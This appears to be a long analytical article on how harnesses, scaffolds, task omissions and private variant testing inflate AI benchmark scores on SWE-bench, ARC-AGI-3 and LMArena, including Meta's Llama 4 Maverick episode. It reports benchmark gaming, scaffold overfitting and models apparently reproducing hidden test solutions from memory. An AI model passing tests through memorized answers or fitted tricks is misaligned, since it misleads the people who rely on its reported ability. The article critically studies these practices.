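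Luck inflates the best result of these searches, just as it inflates the best of ten prompts. In the rerun study that Liu and Han cite, scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points across identical runs. With that much noise, the best of 100 useless edits, each run once, would appear to gain about 3.8 points. Running the winner again would remove most of that apparent gain.

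Rerunning the benchmark does not reveal whether a scaffold has adapted to its tasks. For example, a search might add any of three instructions. "Run the relevant tests before submitting" would help in almost any project, so adding it is ordinary engineering. "Check how the username field handles a trailing newline" describes a single bug, so adding it is leakage. "Use Django's own test runner" would help with nearly half of SWE-bench Verified but would be useless to a programmer who doesn't use Django. This instruction contains no answer and would raise the score on every rerun, but the gain would not be a sign of better programming in general.

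Held-out tasks can expose this kind of fitting. If a scaffold adds 8 points on the tuning tasks and 6 on new ones, most of the improvement is general. If it adds only 1 point on the new ones, the search mostly fitted the scaffold to the tuning tasks. The new tasks should come from different projects, because a random split of SWE-bench Verified would put Django problems on both sides. SWE-bench Pro would suit this purpose, because a tester could tune the scaffold on its public tasks and check it on tasks from private code. The tester should compare gains rather than scores, since the private tasks are harder. In Scale's original runs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one.

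The published evidence on transfer is mixed and mostly concerns other models or ordinary products. Zhang and colleagues credit Agentic Harness Engineering with gains that carry over to other model families, but they also cite a harness that its makers tuned for one model and that gave another a lower score. Across tasks, OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard problems shrank to less than 2 points on the other 447, easier problems, even though nobody had searched for that advantage. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain for a fixed model while token use nearly doubled.

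One submitter to SWE-bench Pro openly described fitting of this kind. According to Morph, the submitter asked Scale in September 2026 not to publish a pending result of 570 out of 731 tasks, or 78%. Seven of the repairs were written after earlier failures on the same tasks, and 371 entries contained traces that matched later versions of the projects or public tests. The result would have looked like a large advance, since the top score in Scale's standard table was 61.5% at the time.

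### Missing tasks and mixed tables

A developer can also change a score by changing which tasks count. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later releases. The usual reason for leaving tasks out is that some do not run reliably, which is also why Epoch AI omitted 16.

Suppose a tester omits 23 of the 500 tasks and a model solves 358 of the remaining 477, or 75.1%. Its score on all 500 would be between 71.6%, if it failed every omitted task, and 76.2%, if it solved them all. The real effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the maintainers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. An omission is reasonable if the tester decides on it before seeing the results and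 applies it to every model. When two developers omit different tasks, they can publish their lists and compare scores on the tasks both used.

The tester also has to distinguish failures caused by infrastructure from those caused by the model. Liu and Han removed attempts that infrastructure faults had ruined, but counted attempts that ran out of time or steps, because those limits are part of the harness. Morph describes a report that some of Scale's grading software timed out after 60 seconds and silently marked slow tests as failures. Correcting those grades would raise a score without favouring any model, provided the tester regraded them all.

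Tables can mix scaffolds too. In Scale's public table for SWE-bench Pro, the top five models, and only those, are marked as run in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 is among them with 51.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5, without the mark, is sixth with 45.9%. The newer models may be better, but the two versions of Opus ran in different scaffolds, so the six-point gap between them may not come from the model alone. Some other entries had a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had 250. The table discloses these differences in footnotes but ranks all the scores together.

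Standard harnesses can differ between evaluators and change over time. The Center for AI Safety also tests every model on SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* names Terminus-2, which Scale does not use. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the newer version receives the model's actions in a different format. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph so that readers would not mistake the upgrade for progress in the models. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that would record such settings beside each score.

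### Who still reports SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required function names or checked for features that were not in the problem report. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

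If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Some may only be very hard, but Claude Opus 5.5's scores above 93% in Liu and Han's experiment suggest that models have sometimes memorized or can infer what the hidden tests require. This may also reduce the measured effect of scaffolds, because a model that has memorized a repair depends less on good tools to find it.

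Other laboratories did not stop at the same time. Morph's September 2026 list of developer-reported scores includes 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has no SWE-bench Verified score for the newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers were starting to leave the test out of launch announcements.

Scaffolds still make scores hard to compare on SWE-bench Pro. Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's own figure, while the top model in Scale's table, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has 61.5%. Scale has not tested Opus 5.5, so nobody can say how much of the 28-point gap comes from the model. In September 2026, Scale released a second version of the public set with 642 checked tasks instead of 731, so two SWE-bench Pro scores may now differ in their tasks as well as their scaffolds.

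## ARC-AGI-3: one model, scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small puzzle games. Its organisers ran the same model in two harnesses and published both scores, so readers don't have to guess how much of a large gap comes from the scaffold, as they do on SWE-bench Pro. Neither harness contains advice about the games, and they differ mainly in what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

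### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games that the foundation built for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

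A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions (roughly the median among people who finished it) and the model finishes in *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. It scores 0 for a level it doesn't finish. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15.

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model finishes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 80 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%. A model that finished all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions on each would score 25%. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

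Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at length or run a program between moves without losing points, so a harness that helps it plan can raise the score a lot.

The grading rule changed soon after the launch in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players and reports a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version of ARC Prize's paper uses the median instead and reports 0.50% for the same model. The more lenient baseline probably explains at least part of the difference.

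ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the grids pass through the model developers' servers. It reserves the last 55 for a competition.

### Why ARC Prize chose a plain harness

ARC Prize's official leaderboard needs software to send the grid to the model and carry out its moves. At launch, ARC Prize said the leaderboard would use no harness, but it now calls this software the standard harness. The system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and adds, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model gets no tools.

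ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. Someone who has played the public games can write a scaffold that already contains their solutions. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. More subtly, builders can design a scaffold for this type of game in general, with strategies or tools chosen to suit the test. Such a scaffold may work on new ARC-AGI-3 games without improving the model's performance on other tasks. In both cases, the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the scaffold.

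According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet argued that a system with general intelligence should not need special help from humans, since ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools.

The standard harness has changed over time. ARC Prize linked to a revision of the default system prompt in a thread reposted as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record score of 1.5%. The revised prompt explicitly invites the model to write down context for later turns. The change is small, but it affects memory, which turned out to matter more than anything else in the harness.

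### Two ways of remembering

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had finished much longer commercial video games. After reading its attempts, they concluded that two features of the harness were making it forget. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains both features.

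On each turn, the standard harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that includes an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning. Suppose the model reasons that a blue square probably turns a bridge, and that two more clicks would confirm it, but its reply contains only the click. On the next turn, the record includes the click but not the reason for it, so the model has to work out the reason again.

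The harness also drops the oldest messages when the record passes 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold about 42 grids at most. ARC Prize's paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, and a model on that level would lose its first moves before it finished. In the version that OpenAI describes, the model would also lose any notes from those moves unless it had copied them into later replies.

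OpenAI changed both features using options in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models. The first option keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can still read its guess about the blue square and its plan for testing that guess. The second, called compaction, replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

A summary also loses information. When OpenAI launched its next model, it acknowledged that compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. But a summary can preserve a rule the model discovered a hundred moves ago, while the standard harness would have dropped the messages containing that discovery.

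On the 25 public games, the two options together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It does not report a score for either option alone, so their separate effects are unknown. It also reports no results on hidden games. This matters less than it would for a tuned scaffold, because neither option contains information about the games.

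### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in both harnesses. It calls the second one the provider adapter, because it uses the memory features that a model's provider designed for it. For Astra, these are the two that OpenAI had turned on in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

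| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

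The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are the highest in their columns, and they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. The 99.9% is also the highest of six nearly identical scores. ARC Prize runs each setting once, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so the differences within the adapter column could easily be chance.

In the standard harness, scores mostly rise with reasoning effort, and the differences are large. But Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With private reasoning turned off, Astra may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may think briefly in private and then lose the result. If so, this exception supports OpenAI's diagnosis.

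Astra's 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to none is harder to interpret. It is 34 points above Astra's score at maximum effort in the standard harness. Astra could still reason in its replies over many turns, so the score does not mean that it solved the games without thinking. But if the setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to preserve, and the 61.5-point gain in that row must come from something else. Compaction is the obvious candidate. Testing each option separately would settle this, but ARC Prize reports results only for the two complete harnesses.

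The adapter also cost less at every level. Its runs used 49% fewer tokens across the games, including public ones, that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort. Repeated sampling raises a score by using more compute, whereas the adapter saved Astra from working out the same things again.

### Should a model have to take notes?

OpenAI's best argument is that the standard harness doesn't run its models the way customers normally use them. OpenAI trains the models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. Any developer can turn on the same options. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after every move is arguably less like the human test than one that keeps it.

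ARC Prize's own paper partly supports OpenAI. In it, ARC Prize wrote that it would test systems "served behind a general-purpose API" without special preparation for the benchmark. It also predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from scaffolds into their own systems, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. Retained reasoning and compaction seem to be such ideas.

ARC Prize replies that the standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve the games. ARC Prize tells the model in the prompt that its reply will carry over, so the model can write down whatever it expects to need. Deciding what to record is part of dealing with an unfamiliar problem, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to do it. Astra partly did this by inventing a shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stands for a sequence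 of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

Another advantage of visible notes is that anyone can read them in the published replays, while the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. Each provider also has its own memory features, so an adapter cannot provide the equal conditions of the standard harness.

ARC Prize concludes that the harnesses measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare behind one minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its provider built for it. This seems right, and neither score corrects the other. The adapter is a fair way to test Astra because its options are general, customers can use them, and the 99.9% comes from hidden games. But a model that needs the adapter has still failed to keep adequate notes, which the standard harness requires.

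OpenAI's claim that its settings match its products also needs updating as the products change. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex option that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session instead of relying on repeated summaries. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks, after which the July settings would no longer quite match what Codex customers get.

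### 99.9% beside 7.8%

A table in the launch announcement lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The other two scores came from the standard harness.

Since Astra's standard score is also known, the gap between Astra and Sol can be split into two parts:

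99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

The first part compares the two models in the standard harness, and the second compares the two harnesses with Astra. About 40% of the apparent improvement therefore came from the change of harness. The change accounts for a larger share of Astra's lead over Opus 5, which is 69.7 points in OpenAI's table and 32.5 points when both models use the standard harness.

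Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% is the unfair step in an otherwise well-documented result. OpenAI had good reason to know that 7.8% was the wrong figure to use, because it had reported in July that the same two options nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. In that post, it also advised people comparing models to rely on tests that use those options. OpenAI could have followed its own advice by running Sol on the semi-private games with the adapter. It could also have included Astra's 62.7% in the table.

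Many readers saw only the two numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage set 99.9% beside 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Willison gave both of Astra's scores on launch day and named the harness behind each. (OpenAI also edited several other figures in the table after publishing it.)

But TNW's headline overcorrects. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 54.9 points, more than the adapter added to Astra. The adapter contains no information about the games, so the 99.9% depends on the model's ability to work out their rules. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

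### Do scaffolds carry over to unfamiliar games?

ARC Prize originally argued for a plain harness partly because of an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model run code to search the history of its moves. Without the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both a variant of the game TR87 and another game, BP35. With it, the model scored 97.1% on the TR87 variant but still 0% on BP35.

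The researchers had worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 was apparently as new to them as BP35. The scaffold therefore seems to have worked well on one unfamiliar game and failed completely on another. ARC Prize nevertheless took the results as clear evidence that a scaffold's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to others, and The Decoder reported the 97.1% on TR87 as a result on a known game. Two games and one model are too little evidence for any general rule, and these results show only that the benefit can be very uneven. They also fit OpenAI's later explanation, because the Duke scaffold mainly gave the model better access to the past.

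Outside developers have since reported nearly perfect scores with Claude Opus 5. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, describes a scaffold that saves every grid to a text file. Opus 5 can search the file, write and run scripts, and then write a list of moves for the scaffold to carry out. It wrote 734 scripts in all. Strands Agents compares the 99.95% with Opus 5's official score of 30.16% and concludes that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness.

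The two scores come from different games. The official score covers the 55 semi-private games, while Strands Agents tested 25 games, which is the size of the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper about another scaffold, confirms that outside researchers generally cannot get the hidden games. Both Strands Agents and TNW mention that a scaffold from the chip company Nvidia also took Opus 5 to 100%, presumably on the public games too. The difference matters even if nobody cheats, because the public games have been online since March 2026, and a developer who improves a scaffold by watching it play them will naturally fix whatever goes wrong there.

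GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are easier to compare because three of them are for the public games. It scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory options. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al.) reports 95.35% with the Schema scaffold, which makes the model write the rules of each game as a program. The scaffold checks the program's predictions against the game so far, and the model uses the program to plan its moves.

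When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at higher effort and kept the better score. This inflates the result somewhat, but it probably does not explain most of the 57-point lead over OpenAI's options. People also came up with the method of writing the rules as a program and built it into the scaffold. That method goes well beyond memory and is the kind of human contribution that ARC Prize wanted to keep out of its scores.

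A capable model may come up with such methods on its own if it has the tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research scaffold that allows code. For one game, Astra built a maze solver, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

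The best evidence on hidden games comes from the ARC Prize competition, whose entries run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a compressed open model. Its agents test guesses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder did not train the model on the test games but did retrain it in other ways, so the score cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

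These results make it hard to argue that purpose-built systems fail on games their builders have not seen. ARC Prize's other objection still holds, because Frieder's system was designed for ARC-AGI-3 and the 75.56% score does not show how the underlying model would handle a new kind of problem without such a system.

### Rivals under each harness

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness and became the first model to reach 100% with the adapter. By then Anthropic and Google also had models above 97%. The standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal, and their adapter scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of every model it has tested:

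| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC Prize's list does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that result is too far above the standard score to have come from the standard harness.

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters, so Anthropic and OpenAI can each cite a column that their model wins. The lead in the standard harness means more because the models' scores there span more than 30 points. With the adapters, every model in the table scores above 97%, so the scores hardly distinguish them, and the 2.3-point gap is little more than one game in 55.

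Fable 5.2's 81.2% also weakens the complaint that the standard harness makes the games unreasonably hard. No model had scored above 1% in March, but by November one model could solve most of the benchmark with visible notes alone. The gains from the adapters don't show whether Fable takes better notes than its rivals. Fable gained 16.5 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 47.7, but Fable could not have gained more than 18.8, and the two companies' adapters are different software.

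### ARC Prize's current policy

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now allows both harnesses, with separate and clearly labelled results. ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default and promises to declare any exception. However, its *Results* list puts all ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column without labelling them. GPT-6.2's 100% is listed above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 5.81%, with no indication of whether the two models had the same kind of memory.

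ARC Prize lists scaffolds from outside developers on a separate community leaderboard and does not normally verify their scores. It may select an exceptional open-source entry for verification. It then reviews the code, runs it on the semi-private games, and, for ARC-AGI-3, accepts the score only if it is within 15 percentage points of the score on the public games. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2.

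This rule works as a test on held-out tasks. A scaffold that scored 99.95% on the public games, as Strands Agents' did, would need about 85% on the semi-private games to pass. ARC Prize's program that replays human moves would fail immediately. But a fixed limit is much less strict for weak systems, since one that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private games would still pass.

The size of a reasonable gap also depends on which set is harder, and ARC Prize's statements on this conflict. It describes the public games as easier in its paper but harder in the policy, where it expects semi-private scores to be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the standard harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper.

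If the policy is right, the allowance can hide some overfitting. For example, a scaffold might score 70% on the public games and 80% on the semi-private ones. If its builder then fits it to the public games until it scores 95% there, with no improvement on the semi-private ones, the gap is 15 points and the entry still passes. The semi-private score is still accurate, so only readers who relied on the 95% would be misled.

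Spending is harder to reconcile with the written rules. The policy allows at most $10,000 for a run on the semi-private games, but the cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. Claude Opus 4.8 had also gone over the limit, and ARC Prize responded by announcing a hard maximum for each game. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks that a model could not complete count as incorrect. If a limit ended one model's games early but not another's, it would lower the first model's score for a reason unrelated to its ability.

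## Llama 4 on LMArena: testing one version and releasing another

ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores because it ran one model in two harnesses. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, with an LMArena score from a different version of the model. Every model on LMArena ran in much the same harness, so a full description of the harness would not have revealed that the versions differed.

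### How votes become a ranking

LMArena is a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible do not count. The site has no answer key, so the ranking measures which answers people prefer.

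A plain average of wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, and the site converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. The site can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents.

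### What Meta disclosed

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement of 5 April, credited Maverick with the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found fine print describing the tested version, which Meta had not released, as "optimized for conversationality".

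The claim about cost therefore combined one model's performance with another's price. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the chat version, and The Decoder found that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Customers usually pay by the token, so the chat version might also have cost more to use, even at the same price per token.

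LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The drop looks worse than it was, because many models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. With "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting, the chat version fell only from second place to fifth, so its high rank did not depend entirely on presentation.

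LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both reported that the existing rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But a year earlier LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, had published a policy limiting the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, reach through an API or use as a service. The chat version does not seem to have met that condition, so LMArena shares the blame for listing it.

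Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, calling it "simply not true", and attributed the models' uneven quality to early problems in the software running them. His denial is irrelevant to the LMArena score, because a developer can train a model to please voters without seeing any of their questions in advance.

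The remark that the results "were fudged a little bit" comes from a Financial Times interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, which other outlets reported in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes LeCun as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the same explanation. The plural "benchmarks" suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena, but LeCun names no other test in the quoted remarks. He describes choosing between models there, not training on test questions, so the remarks do not contradict Al-Dahle.

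### Twenty-seven private versions

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many versions of its models on LMArena before the release. The researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4, and 10 to Google. LMArena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. A company received its variants' scores privately and could choose to publish only the one it preferred.

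Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to model developers, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that the policy was secret or favoured large companies. In March 2024, LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models. It says any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they build more models. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

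The 2024 rules describe anonymous tests with private results but don't mention testing several variants of one model. LMArena added explicit permission for this to its rules only in May 2025. Singh and colleagues learned of the practice in conversations with the organisers. Equal permission is of little use to a developer who doesn't know about it, although the nine Cohere models show that smaller companies could get access once they asked.

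### How much choosing the best version adds

Like the best of ten prompts, the best of several variants leads partly because of luck and partly because it is better. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary box. LMArena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the team chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because doubling the width would double the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

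The 11 points are a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score roughly 14 points too high. Real differences between variants would add to this. LMArena does not count those differences as bias, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". That is a good defence of private testing when the company releases the winner, but it fails for Maverick because users never got the model that voters had favoured.

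The team also ran a small experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. But a company that may publish the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

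LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new votes arrive. Discarding the votes used to choose which variant to publish would remove it at once. If the site instead pools those votes with new ones, an 11-point excess from 3,000 early votes is still 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and 1 point after 30,000. The excess is largest at launch, when the developer puts the score in its announcement and reporters repeat it.

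### Who receives the voters' questions

Private variants also supply data to their developer, because every comparison sends a visitor's prompt to the company running the model. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

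LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputes the claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, citing an official figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only models whose developers also publish their training materials or code under open-source terms, while the 40.9% also includes models such as Llama whose weights are free to download. Adding the paper's estimates for both groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

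To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of LMArena conversations in its training data. The team then used GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena users.

| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
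|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has a fixed question list and no human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the live ones. But that correlation applies to models in general, and a model trained to imitate LMArena conversations might do better with GPT-4o than with human voters. The experiment shows that training on this data can improve a model's performance on similar requests without improving its general knowledge, but it does not measure the gain with real voters.

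Some advantage is likely even on the live site because questions repeat. In January, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

### The rules since the affair

LMArena has revised its rules several times. The versions from LMArena (2025) and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) treat private testing more openly than the 2024 rules did:

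| Rules | Several private variants | Label for scores with votes from before release | Written confirmation that the released model is the tested one |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not mentioned | None | Not required |
| May 2025 | Allowed | "Provisional" if more than 10 variants ran in parallel | Not required |
| April 2026 | Allowed | "Preliminary" for any number of variants | Required for early releases on Arena |

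The early releases in the last row are models that visitors can use on Arena before they are available elsewhere. The developer must publicly promise to make the model generally available within two weeks. If Arena finds that the released model differs from the tested one, it removes the score until it can retest the model. These conditions remain in a later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. They would have covered Maverick if Meta had listed the chat version as an early release.

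Neither version extends the written confirmation to a model that goes from anonymous testing straight to an ordinary release. If the released model differs from the one tested, new votes on the public model would gradually correct the score, and the "preliminary" label warns readers in the meantime. Outsiders can also check a downloadable model by running the released weights and comparing the answers, but they depend more on the developer's word when a model is available only through an API.

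Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and setting a public limit of perhaps three variants at a time, but Arena did neither. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score, but results for unreleased variants remain private. Arena did agree to list the models it retires, after Singh's team found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although only 47 were officially retired.

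The April 2026 rules also let a developer choose the system prompt for its public model. The system prompt is part of the harness, so changing it could make answers longer or friendlier without changing the model. Customers could copy the prompt only if the developer published it. The later version of the rules no longer contains this permission.

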